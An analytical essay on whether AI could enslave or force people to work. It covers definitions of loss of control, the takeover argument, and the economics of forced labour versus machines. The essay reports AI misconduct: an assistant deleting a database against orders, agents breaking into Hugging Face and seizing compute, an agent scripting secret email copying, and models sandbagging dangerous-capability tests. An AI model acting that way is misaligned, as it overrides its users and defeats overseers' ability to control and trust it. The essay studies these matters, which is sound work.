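The treaty definitions of slavery and forced labour specify that the victim is a person, but not who must exercise the powers of ownership or exact the work. The handbook by the ILO and IOE describes the slave as under the control of "another person", but that wording is an explanation for employers and not part of the treaty. An AI's inability to own property does not matter either, because no human slaveholder today has valid legal title to a slave. If an AI could confine people, move them around and dispose of them as it liked, their condition would meet the 1926 definition of slavery.

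Theories of coercion are harder to apply to AI, since nearly all of them require the coercer to be a person. This requirement is a reasonable way to distinguish threats from storms and famines. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a difference that matters more here, which is that a coercer's behaviour, unlike the weather's, depends on whether victims are likely to give in. An AI agent that makes threats because they work, and would drop them if they stopped working, resembles a coercer in this respect, whether or not it is conscious. When software merely issues warnings that a manager has written, the manager is the coercer.

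Patterson's account fits an AI less well, because the masters he studied gained honour from the dishonour of their slaves, and an AI might have no use for honour.

The main gap in the law is punishment. States that have ratified the 1930 convention must make forced labour a crime. Their courts can fine a company or jail its director, but they could not punish an AI in these ways because it has no legal property or liberty to lose. If a developer or operator used the AI to force people to work, prosecutors can charge that person. If nobody controlled the AI, there might be no one to charge. Victims would still have a claim on the state, because the 2014 protocol to the convention requires countries to protect victims of forced labour and give them access to remedies. That duty does not obviously depend on finding a human perpetrator.

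## What loss of control means and how it differs from enslavement

If an AI that answered to nobody forced people to work, AI researchers would call that loss of control. But they also use the term for many other situations, most of which involve no forced labor. They disagree about how serious and lasting a failure has to be to count.

### Outside anyone's control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition of their report required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a situation counted if control could be regained, but only at extreme cost. The new definition includes such situations.

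The word "anyone's" matters for questions about enslavement. If a dictator uses AI to run labour camps, the prisoners have no say over the AI, but the dictator does, so nobody has lost control of it in this sense. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) found experts divided. Some expect whoever builds superintelligence first to keep it under control and dominate everyone else, while others expect humanity to lose control of it. People who fear that humans will use superintelligence to dominate others are therefore assuming that the technical problem of controlling it can be solved.

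According to Bengio and colleagues, people would lose control of AI systems only if the systems could undermine human control and tended to use that ability, and if people deployed them where they had the opportunity. An AI that could escape but never tried to would not cause a loss of control, and neither would one that tried but had no access to anything important.

They focus on AI systems actively undermining control, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) examines people passively ceding it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, people could even give up control on purpose by releasing highly autonomous systems.

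The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), includes deception, self-replication and power-seeking. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that such things already happen, citing a coding assistant that wiped a company's live database after its users had told it not to change anything. The EU definition arguably covers this incident because the users could not reliably direct the assistant, but Bengio and colleagues' definition does not, because the users easily regained control.

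### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that loss of control comes in degrees. They searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions from governance documents. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. The researchers graded these 12 by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm).

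The result is a scale with three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. Stix and colleagues set the threshold between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The scenarios they priced ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, so even the least damaging was about 20 times the threshold.

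The grading uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so a short, devastating event and a mild one that nobody can stop would look alike if they cost the same. Cost would also be a bad guide to some of the outcomes people mean by enslavement. Slaveholders have often grown rich, and a world in which machines made every decision and kept people comfortable might show no economic loss.

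Of the 12 scenarios, four end in extinction, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. None is classified under forced labour. This is only weak evidence that researchers consider enslavement unlikely, because Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment as too uncertain to quantify, which may have excluded some scenarios of enslavement.

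### Control as setting and reaching goals

Ze Shen Chin and three colleagues complain that people who write about loss of control rarely explain what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and buying a ticket doesn't give anyone control of a lottery, because winning would be luck.

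Their account has four conditions, illustrated here by a city that wants safe tap water. First, the city must be able to set goals and change them. Its council has to meet, agree on a standard and tighten it when scientists discover a new pollutant.

Second, it needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Technicians test the water, a manager decides how to respond, and engineers close a pipe or add a chemical. Then the technicians test again, partly to see whether the intervention made a difference.

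The third condition is requisite variety, a term the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used in 1956. It means that whoever wants to reach a goal must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A treatment plant that can handle ordinary rain but not a flood lacks this capacity, and so does a laboratory that tests the water only once a year, however good its instruments are.

The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. If a city pays a contractor for each water sample, he may collect them all from the nearest tap. He would meet his target, but the city would learn nothing about the rest of its pipes.

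If any of these conditions fails, the city has lost some control over its water, whatever the cause. Suppose people use AI to send the water company thousands of convincing but false reports of contamination. The technicians cannot check them all, so they miss a real leak. The city has lost control of its water because its capacity no longer matches its problems, but no AI has taken over the waterworks or tried to. Chin and colleagues describe something similar in courts, where fake evidence takes much less effort to generate than to check, and at research journals, which receive floods of machine-written papers.

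People can also lose their own skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after working with it for three months. If the software then failed, their patients would be worse off than before the clinicians started using it, even though the software would not have benefited.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately undermines its overseers, from accidental loss of control. Accidental loss can happen when AI agents compete for energy or money faster than anyone can intervene. It requires something like a circuit breaker, which stops everything at once, while an adversarial AI requires a response that can escalate.

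Chin and colleagues also put their idea in mathematical form. Let g be a goal and s a system for reaching it, such as the laboratory, the manager and the engineers together. Then f(g, s) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control of a goal if f(g, s) = yes for at least one system available to them. A city can therefore be in control of its water but not its traffic, and asking whether humanity has lost control makes little sense without saying which people have lost it and over what.

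On this account, enslavement is one way of losing control. A slave cannot act on most of her own goals, and her master holds the means she would need to reach them. Her master gains the control she loses, but control can also be lost without anyone gaining it. When false reports swamp the laboratory, for example, nobody gains control over the city's water.

The definition is very broad. Under it, a family whose car breaks down on the way to the airport has lost control of its holiday, and Chin and colleagues accept that people have long been losing control in this sense. Bengio and colleagues' definition is better for warning of an unusual danger. But Chin and colleagues are right that keeping an AI under control is different from getting what people need, and that people can fail at one without failing at the other.

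### The argument for a takeover

Warnings that AI will seize power usually rest on an argument with four premises:

1. People will build AI agents capable of taking power from humanity.
2. Some of these agents will have goals that nobody intended.
3. Power is useful for most goals, so these agents will try to get it.
4. People will fail to correct or stop them in time.

If all four are true, some AI agents will take power from humanity. Dung defends a similar argument for disempowerment by 2100 in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. One of his premises is that people would build such AI, mainly because of incentives and the difficulty of coordinating a halt. He has no separate premise about failing to stop it, since an AI that people could stop in time would not be capable of disempowering them.

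Some experts reject the first premise because they think AI will never be capable enough. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for as long as a takeover would require. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The usual reply is that agents are improving. By the same report's figures, the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The February judgement is no longer very reassuring, because in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In September, according to Veiga, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Even if that forecast proved correct, taking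 over the internet would still be some way from taking over the world.

The second premise has some support because training does not ensure that AI models do what their developers want. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human evaluators like, and evaluators make mistakes. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, such feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Early evidence also suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit such mistakes. Unintended goals are therefore quite likely, but small mismatches would not set an AI against humanity. Most failures so far have been small, and developers can retrain a model that misbehaves. Loss of control does not strictly require this premise, though, because someone could instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of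 malice or because they thought AI systems should be free.

The third premise moves from what is useful to what an agent will do. A billion pounds would be useful for almost anything, but most people never rob a bank, because they want other things more, would be content with less, and expect the police to catch them. An agent might likewise have a modest goal, or one that includes respect for the law. Defenders reply that people hold back largely because they care about others and fear punishment, and that an agent with the wrong goals might do neither. This is a good reply for agents with open-ended, long-term goals, such as making as much money as possible. It is less convincing for an agent with a short task, such as finishing a spreadsheet by Friday, because seizing power would take longer than doing the task.

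Critics of the fourth premise expect people to notice a dangerous AI and switch it off. Bengio and colleagues found that, so far, models that misbehaved in laboratories have typically failed in basic ways or been caught. However, models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and in some experiments they have scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. A developer could therefore test a dangerous AI, find nothing wrong and release it. Nobody knows whether monitoring will improve faster than the ability to evade it, so this is probably the hardest premise to judge.

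None of the four premises involves an AI wanting human labour. All of them could be true in a world where robots did every job. People matter to the argument because they might get in an AI's way or have things it could use, such as computers, money and electricity. An AI could also use their labour, but that would be an additional claim.

The difference also affects how likely each outcome is. Suppose someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. For the AI to make people work, it would also have to want human labour and use force to get it. If there were a one-in-ten chance of that after a takeover, the chance of forced labour would be about 4%. These numbers are made up, but with any numbers, forced labour that follows from a takeover cannot be more likely than the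 takeover.

### Three forms of disempowerment

An AI could also gain power without people losing any. A country that learns to make its own vaccines becomes more powerful without weakening its neighbours. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, therefore asks what it would mean for AI to gain power and for humans to lose it, and what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. Chin and colleagues summarise the three forms of disempowerment he discusses as domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

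Domination means that AI actively exercises power over people. This is narrower than the usual philosophical sense, which also covers unused power. Of Bales's three forms, domination most resembles slavery, because the AI gives orders and people have to obey. It would amount to slavery if the AI exercised the powers of an owner, but machines that merely enforced a curfew would dominate a city without enslaving it. Neither domination nor slavery requires that people be made to work.

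Incapacitation means that AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want. For example, an AI might cut off a region's electricity because it needed that electricity itself. The people there would lose a great deal, but the AI would not be giving them orders and might not even notice them. This is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by losing control through disruption.

Disenfranchisement means that AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. People might still be numerous and prosperous, as they are in one of the outcomes that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes. They would resemble Swiss women before 1971, who could not vote in national elections but were not slaves. However, Swiss women could campaign for the vote and eventually won it, and an AI might not give people that chance.

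A slave's master usually commands her, keeps her from getting what she needs on her own, and decides what will become of her. But someone can suffer any one of these without being a slave.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They had access to its systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI later said the break-in was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, and he called the incident a significant loss of control.

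Whether he is right depends on the definition. The incident meets the EU's definition because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It also meets the definition a United Nations scientific panel gave in September, which describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It probably does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI recovered. Stix and colleagues would judge the incident by its damage, and would probably call it a deviation if the damage was less than about $1.4 billion.

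The incident gives some support to the third premise of the takeover argument, because the agents had a limited task and still sought access to systems they had not been given. But they sought access that might help with a test, which is very different from trying to rule people. The incident also supports the fourth premise to some extent, since OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until six days after the break-in ended.

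Nobody had to work for the agents. Engineers at both companies presumably spent long days cleaning up after them, but they were working for their employers and were paid.

### Control and forced labour in four cases

Someone can lose control of an AI with or without forced labour, and the same is true of keeping control. That gives four combinations.

| | No forced labour | Forced labour |
|---|---|---|
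| Control kept | AI companies hire people in poorer countries to label toxic material | An employer keeps a warehouse worker's passport and uses software to stop her leaving |
| Control lost | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | An agent that nobody can switch off threatens to freeze a woman's bank account unless she clears its conveyor belts |

Only the two cases on the left are real. Many employers confiscate workers' passports, but no AI outside human control is known to have forced people to work.

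The top left corner is not necessarily a good place to be, as the data labellers show. Chin and colleagues count the labellers' work as exploitation, and it may be if the pay is unfair or the material harmful. It would become forced labour only if someone made them do it under threat of a penalty. In either case, the AI companies would be in full control of their systems.

A case moves from the top row to the bottom when people can no longer stop or correct the AI. It moves from left to right when someone or something starts using threats to force people to work. These changes are separate and have different causes.

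Hugging Face belongs in the bottom row only under one of the broader definitions. An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is harder to place. One of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this behaviour was related to training models to resist malicious instructions. The agent was plainly misaligned at that moment, but it sent nothing, so it is hard to say that OpenAI lost control of anything.

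### The outages of November 2026

Less than a week before that disclosure, a series of large computer failures began in the United States. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, a nationwide order grounded flights on 13 November, and United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had problems on 16 November. That evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin brought up "SI" on Fox News, using the Trump administration's name for AI, which is short for super intelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, quotes him as saying, "I believe that it's the SI."

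But Mullin was repeating a theory from someone in the technology industry, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). The theory was that AI writes and repairs code faster than older systems can handle. Mullin also called the failures unrelated and said he was 98% certain that they were not a cyberattack. The problem with the flights appears to have come from an old router, and the one at JPMorgan from a software fault.

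Banks and the National Security Agency gave Congress a different explanation, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), which relies on a report in the *Washington Sun*. They said AI models had found so many security flaws that organisations were rushing to install more fixes at once than their systems could handle. This account is second-hand, but it is more specific than Mullin's and fits his later remark about new technology on top of very old computers. The number of outages may also not have been very unusual. Rob Karas, an official at the government's cybersecurity agency, compared that week's outages with the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026).

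None of these accounts involves an AI that escaped human control. If the banks are right, people chose to install the repairs and could have installed them more slowly, so the outages do not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition. A passenger stuck at the airport had still lost control of her journey in Chin and colleagues' sense, though the AI that found the flaws did not control her.

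## Would a superintelligent AI have any use for human workers?

A superintelligence that could build and run machines for every job would have little economic reason to force people to work. Forced workers need food, rest and guards, and a good enough machine would do the same job for less. An AI that was still short of robots might badly need human workers. But masters have usually kept their slaves alive for the sake of their work, and an AI that didn't need human workers would lack that reason to keep people alive.

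### Why Russian landowners wanted serfs

Domar (1969) argues in *The Causes of Slavery* that masters had most to gain from forced labour where workers were scarce. His main example is Russia. From the late fifteenth century the Russian state fought long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them land. But Russia had plenty of land and few peasants, and the peasants could move to newly conquered territory in the east and south-east. A landowner had to offer workers about as much as they could make by farming for themselves, which left almost nothing for him. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to leave, and by the mid-seventeenth century they were serfs. Landowners could then keep most of what peasants produced beyond what they needed to survive. In Russian novels of the early nineteenth century, a landowner's standing still depended more on how many "souls", or serfs,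 he owned than on how much land he had.

A shortage of workers gives masters a motive to force people to work, but they also need the means to do so. Land was abundant in the American North, yet most farms there were family farms because no government tied farm workers to an employer.

Domar also explained why an owner might keep slaves even if free people worked better. Suppose a free worker produces goods worth 130 a day and is paid 100, while a slave produces only 90 but costs 50 to feed and supervise. The owner makes 30 a day from the free worker and 40 from the slave, so he keeps the slave, although the country would be richer if he hired the free worker instead.

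This advantage disappears when workers become plentiful. Once competition for jobs pushes wages down to subsistence, a free worker costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble. Domar wrote that slaves then become "free provided they stay poor". Lagerlöf's *The Roads To and From Serfdom* (2002) models a similar idea mathematically. In the model, guards have to eat but produce nothing, so when wages are low enough, a ruler does better to free his slaves and hire them back. This helps explain why slavery was rare among hunter-gatherers, common in societies that farmed without ploughs, and less common again in more densely populated farming societies.

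The historical evidence only partly fits this theory. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, studied 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that more land per worker increased coercion. But the Black Death killed a large part of England's workforce in the fourteenth century, and serfdom did not return there. Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain this.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) can explain why a shortage of workers sometimes increases coercion and sometimes reduces it. In its model, an employer spends money on "guns", which can mean anything from armed guards to confiscated identity documents. Guns reduce the benefit a worker would get by leaving from u to u − g, where g is the harm the employer can do to her as she leaves, so she will accept a worse deal. A shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce, which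 makes forced work more valuable, but it also improves their opportunities elsewhere, for instance in towns, which makes them harder to hold. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger.

Robots would reverse both effects, much as a huge influx of new workers would. People would have fewer other jobs to turn to, so employers could coerce them more easily. But the goods those people made would also become cheaper, so employers would gain less from coercion. If robots became cheap enough, the fall in prices would outweigh the loss of other jobs, because nobody would have a reason to pay even one guard to obtain goods worth almost nothing.

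### When force pays

The economics of slavery leads to a simple condition. Let w be the daily wage of a free worker, s the cost of keeping a forced worker alive, g the cost of guarding her (a different g from the one in the model of guns), and m the cost of a machine that does the same day's work. Forcing her to work pays only if

s + g < w and s + g < m.

Suppose a free worker's wage is 100 a day, and a forced worker costs 20 a day to keep alive and 30 to guard. The forced worker then costs 50 a day, half as much as the free one. The table shows what happens as the machine gets cheaper.

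| Machine's cost per day | Cheapest alternative to force | What the master gains by using force |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Free worker at 100 | 50 |
| 100 | Free worker or machine at 100 | 50 |
| 60 | Machine at 60 | 10 |
| 50 | Machine at 50 | 0 |
| 20 | Machine at 20 | A loss of 30 |
| 10 | Machine at 10 | A loss of 40 |

Forced labor stops being profitable when the machine's cost falls to 50. Below 20, even a volunteer who needed no guards would be too expensive, because her food would cost more than the machine.

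The table assumes that forced and free workers are equally productive. If a forced worker does only 60% as much, a full day's work from her costs about 83, and coercion becomes unprofitable earlier as machines get cheaper. AI could also make coercion cheaper. If cameras and software reduced the cost of guarding from 30 to 5, force would remain profitable until machines cost 25. Better surveillance could therefore prolong forced labour, but a worker would still cost at least as much as her food. Robots might make food cheaper too, and if subsistence fell to 5 and guarding to 1, force would again be cheaper than a machine that cost 10. Whether forced labour is profitable therefore depends on how the cost of keeping a worker compares with the cost of a machine.

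*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) argues that threats of pain work better for jobs that mainly require effort, and rewards for jobs that mainly require care. An overseer can easily see whether someone is digging, but not whether she is pruning a vine well, and a frightened or angry worker may do lasting damage to the vine. In the mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free.

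Machines took over most carrying and grinding long ago. The jobs people might still do better than robots are more likely to require care or judgement, and forcing people to work is least effective in such jobs. Kevin Warwick described machines keeping human labourers to cross rough ground and climb into awkward spaces. These labourers would be worth keeping only as long as a robot that climbed equally well cost more than feeding and guarding them.

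### Comparative advantage

Some people reply that even a machine that is better at everything would gain by trading with humans. This follows from the theory of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade unless one is better at every job by the same margin.

Suppose a robot can make 100 circuit boards or sort 50 crates of scrap metal in a day, while a person can make one board or sort five crates. The robot is 100 times faster at making boards but only ten times faster at sorting. For each crate sorted, the robot gives up the chance to make two boards, while the person gives up only a fifth of a board.

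If they trade at one board per crate, the person can spend her day sorting five crates and receive five boards, when she could have made only one herself. The AI that owns the robot gives her five boards, but the robot would have made ten fewer boards if it had sorted the crates itself. Both sides gain, even though the robot is better at both jobs.

But the AI will never pay the person more than two boards for a crate, because sorting one itself would mean making only two fewer boards. Her five crates a day can therefore earn her ten boards at most. If the robot costs 100 a day to own and run, each board costs 1 to make, and her day's work is worth at most 10. Trade raises her income from 1 to as much as 10, but she needs 20 to stay alive, so she still starves.

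Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something to trade, but not that they can live on what they get for it. Someone who owns a field can turn down the AI's offer and eat what she grows, so she is safer than someone who rents land or buys food. The AI may want the same land for solar panels, and if it offers more than the renter or food buyer can earn, that person will no longer be able to afford the land or the food grown on it, even though no one has threatened her.

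The theory also assumes that both sides keep what they own. It compares trading with not trading, but doesn't consider that the stronger side could take the weaker side's property. For an AI that nobody can punish, taking property might require fewer resources than trading for it.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence might want human output. In the paper's example, an AI needs zinc and could mine it better than people can. But its processors might be more useful for designing tiny machines or solving problems of interstellar engineering, so it leaves the mining to people.

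A superintelligence could save its best processors for other work without hiring people to do its mining. A surgeon who types fast may still hire a typist because she cannot build herself a second pair of hands, but a superintelligence could build a simple mining robot with just enough computing power to find zinc. People would have to compete with that robot, which might be very cheap.

### Tax, theft and replacement

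Thompson's main argument allows for an AI that takes things by force. In one part of his model, people can neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and it chooses between trading with them, stealing everything they have and taxing them. Stealing brings in a large amount the first time, but people then have less reason to produce, so later thefts bring in only a small amount. Taxing brings in a moderate amount every time, because it leaves people enough to make further work worthwhile.

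The choice depends on how patient the AI is. Thompson measures patience by a number δ between 0 and 1, which is how much the AI values a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit this year. It prefers taxing to stealing if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI can either steal from people, which gets it 100 now and 10 in each later period, or tax them 60 in every period, starting now. It will tax them if it values income one period away at least about 44% as much as income now. If it values that income 90% as much, taxing people forever is worth 600 to the AI, and stealing is worth 190.

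Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the same arrangement, in which the AI becomes a "rational slave-owner". It would have no reason to be pointlessly cruel, and would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this made them productive enough. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could keep backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan. He also warns that training AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make theft more attractive to it.

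This is a convincing account of how a slave-owner should treat people he needs, but the model doesn't let the AI replace people with machines. Suppose it could clear everyone off the land, get nothing in the first year while it built a mine, and then have robots produce 80 a year. With a δ of 0.9, that would be worth 720, more than the 600 from taxing people. An AI with a δ below 0.75 would rather keep the taxpayers. In this version, a more patient AI is more dangerous because it is more willing to wait for the robots.

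Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human goods. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goals. He also thinks people might be able to bribe it to do less harm, but it is hard to see what they could offer it if it did not need anything they produced.

### People as a power source

Tim Coulson suggested that AI might make people pedal to generate its electricity. A reasonably fit person can pedal at about 100 watts for several hours. An eight-hour day at that rate would produce 0.8 kilowatt-hours, which is enough to boil about eight litres of water and is worth 12 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

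The cyclist has to eat, though. Muscles turn only about a fifth to a quarter of the energy they use into movement, and the rest of the body needs energy day and night. Someone who pedalled for eight hours would need roughly 4,500 kilocalories a day, or 5.2 kilowatt-hours, and about 15% of that would go into turning the pedals, before any losses in the generator. If she ate only rice at a dollar a kilogram, it would cost about $1.25, ten times the value of the electricity. The AI would do better to burn the rice in a power station, which could generate about two kilowatt-hours from it.

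An AI that needed energy would get more from solar panels than from growing rice to feed human cyclists. Crops store at most about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, and a cyclist turns 15% of that into pedalling power, or 0.15% of the original sunlight. An ordinary solar panel turns about 20% of sunlight into electricity, so a field of panels would produce more than 130 times as much power as the same field growing rice for cyclists.

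Even in large numbers, humans would be a poor source of power. Matching the one-gigawatt output of a large nuclear reactor would take ten million people pedalling at any given moment, or 30 million working in three shifts. The humans in *The Matrix*, who serve as batteries without pedalling, would be no better, because the roughly 100 watts of heat that a resting body gives off all comes from its food.

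Human brains would probably be more useful to an AI than human legs. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which is very little for what it can do, so an AI with plenty of people and a shortage of electricity might want them to think for it. But a superintelligence would think better than they do, and it would have to feed the whole body, not just the brain. Forced mental work is also hard to supervise, because a guard cannot easily tell whether a prisoner is thinking hard.

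### Yudkowsky and Soares on horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that people are useful for many things but are rarely the best way of doing any of them. Both researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. One of their examples is chess, where a team of a human and an AI can beat a human playing alone but now loses to an AI playing alone. They also reject the idea that an AI would want people for the variety of their opinions, since it could design much more varied minds that used less energy.

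They think it is a mistake to start with an outcome one likes, such as AI keeping humans around, and then look for reasons an AI might want it. They recommend starting with what the AI wants and asking how it could get more of that with the fewest resources. The same advice applies to frightening outcomes. Someone who starts by imagining enslaved humans can always think of a job for them, such as pedalling to generate electricity, but an AI that wanted electricity would be unlikely to choose that method.

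The argument sets too high a standard, however, because an AI could use people even if they were not the best means to its goal. It would have reason to keep them if they used so few resources that replacing them wasn't worth the trouble, and the trade in circuit boards and scrap showed that even a much worse worker can be worth hiring. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people use too many resources, because an AI could find better uses for the matter and energy that keep them alive.

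In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to horses. The number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, as motor vehicles replaced them. Some farms still had work for horses, and some people kept them for sport or because they loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even fewer would be left if engineers had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. They conclude that humans would survive only if they stayed useful to a superintelligence or if it cared about them, and they consider both unlikely if companies race to build one.

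Forced labour is worthwhile to an owner only while the worker's upkeep costs less than another way of doing the same work, as the history of horses illustrates. Horses worked in harness and cost their owners feed and stabling rather than wages. When a tractor could do the same work for less than the cost of the feed, owners stopped making them work. Most horses did not go free when the work ended, because their owners had little reason to keep feeding them or to breed new ones.

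The comparison with horses is weaker as a forecast of how many humans there will be. Horses depended on their owners for food and for permission to breed, whereas people own farms, have children without needing an employer's permission, and can pass laws about machines. Falling demand for human work would not by itself make people die out. They would first have to lose control of the things that keep them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that to happen, but the history of the horse doesn't show that it will.

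Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, also doubts that an AI would enslave people, but he is much more hopeful. He calls slavery "likely a sub-optimal way" to get physical or mental labour out of humans. He argues that robots would be cheaper and more reliable for physical work, and that a superintelligence would not need human ideas. If it still wanted something from people, he says, it could use drugs, subtle manipulation or brainwashing. He gives no calculations, but those for the cyclist support his claim about physical work.

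His last point is not very reassuring. Someone whom an AI had drugged into working contentedly would need fewer guards than a prisoner, which would lower g in the condition above and make it easier for unfree work to be profitable. But she would still have to eat, and a machine that cost less than her food would replace her.

### Why an AI might want human work anyway

The first objection to the argument is that people could be made to support themselves. In the example, the master buys the food, but serfs grew their own. Domar points out that Russian serfs survived, and even multiplied, while working for themselves half the time or less. A superintelligence could likewise let people run their farms and towns and demand two days' work a week. It would pay nothing for their food and perhaps very little for guards.

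The best economic case for forced labour under a superintelligence depends on how much the AI wants the land and energy that people use. If a machine could do a person's work for 10 a day, forcing her to work two days a week would be worth 20 a week to the AI. If the AI could earn more than that from her share of the land and energy, it would lose by leaving them to her. Van Belle thinks a superintelligence could easily get its resources elsewhere, and that outer space would probably be a better source. It could then leave people their land, but an AI with such ample resources might not bother to collect 20 a week from each person.

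An AI might also want something that only humans can provide. Van Belle suggests that it might prize people's capacity to fall in love, enjoy a meal or be moved by a sunset, if it could not fully have such experiences itself. No machine could then replace people, however cheap it was, and the AI would only have to choose between forcing people and paying them. Payment would probably work better for many purposes. If the AI wanted songs by human composers, for example, it would need careful work, which people do badly under threat. It might also want people around without asking them to do anything, as people want pets.

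Experiments are a more worrying possibility. An AI that wanted to know how humans behave in captivity would have to capture people, because volunteers who were free to go home would not be captives. It might also make them work as part of the experiment. This would be forced labour in the strict sense, and the AI would have a reason to do it however cheap robots were.

Finally, a superintelligence might want to rule people for its own sake. Human masters have not always sought profit. Domar mentions in a note that owners may keep slaves for social prestige even when slavery no longer pays. In the nineteenth century, British prisons made inmates turn a crank thousands of times a day, often only to move paddles through a box of sand. An AI that valued obedience in itself could make people pedal bicycles that generated no electricity.

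It is unclear where an AI would get such a goal. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that the urge to dominate comes not from intelligence but from natural selection, which rewards selfish and aggressive creatures. It likens AI systems to dogs, because breeders removed dogs that attacked people and companies correct or withdraw chatbots that behave badly. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues instead that competition between companies and between armies is itself a kind of natural selection and will favour selfish systems.

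The comparison with dogs is less reassuring because developers cannot see everything they are selecting for. A breeder notices when a dog bites, but an AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. An AI could also acquire the goal without natural selection. AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about people who wanted power, and a human ruler could deliberately train an AI to value obedience.

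Still, most goals that would lead an AI to seek power give it no reason to prefer a human worker to a cheaper robot. A superintelligence with plenty of machines would enslave people only if it wanted human work for some reason other than what the work produced, or if it thought it worthwhile to take a share of what self-supporting people produced.

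## While AI still needs people: payment, persuasion and threats

AI systems still depend on people to mine metals, build chip factories and keep data centres running. An AI with goals of its own would therefore have a reason to direct human workers, at least until robots could replace them. The fear that AI will force people to work is thus most plausible in the near future. But an AI can also pay people or persuade them, and there is no known case of an AI forcing anyone to work.

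### Coulson and Stock

In an essay for the magazine The European in November 2026, Tim Coulson argued that AI relies on people to service its data centres and energy supply and to build new machines. As long as that lasts, "it would be daft to wipe us out", as Hohmann quotes him. Coulson fears that AI will domesticate people, as people once domesticated farm animals. People would come to rely on AI for dull everyday tasks, and its requests for help would gradually become orders. This argument about the years before machines can look after themselves is stronger than his idea of people pedalling to power data centres, which is the weakest part of his case.

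If people could get food or money only through an AI, it could turn a request into an order by threatening to withhold them. But while AI needs people, they also have power over it, because the technicians who keep a data centre running can let it fail.

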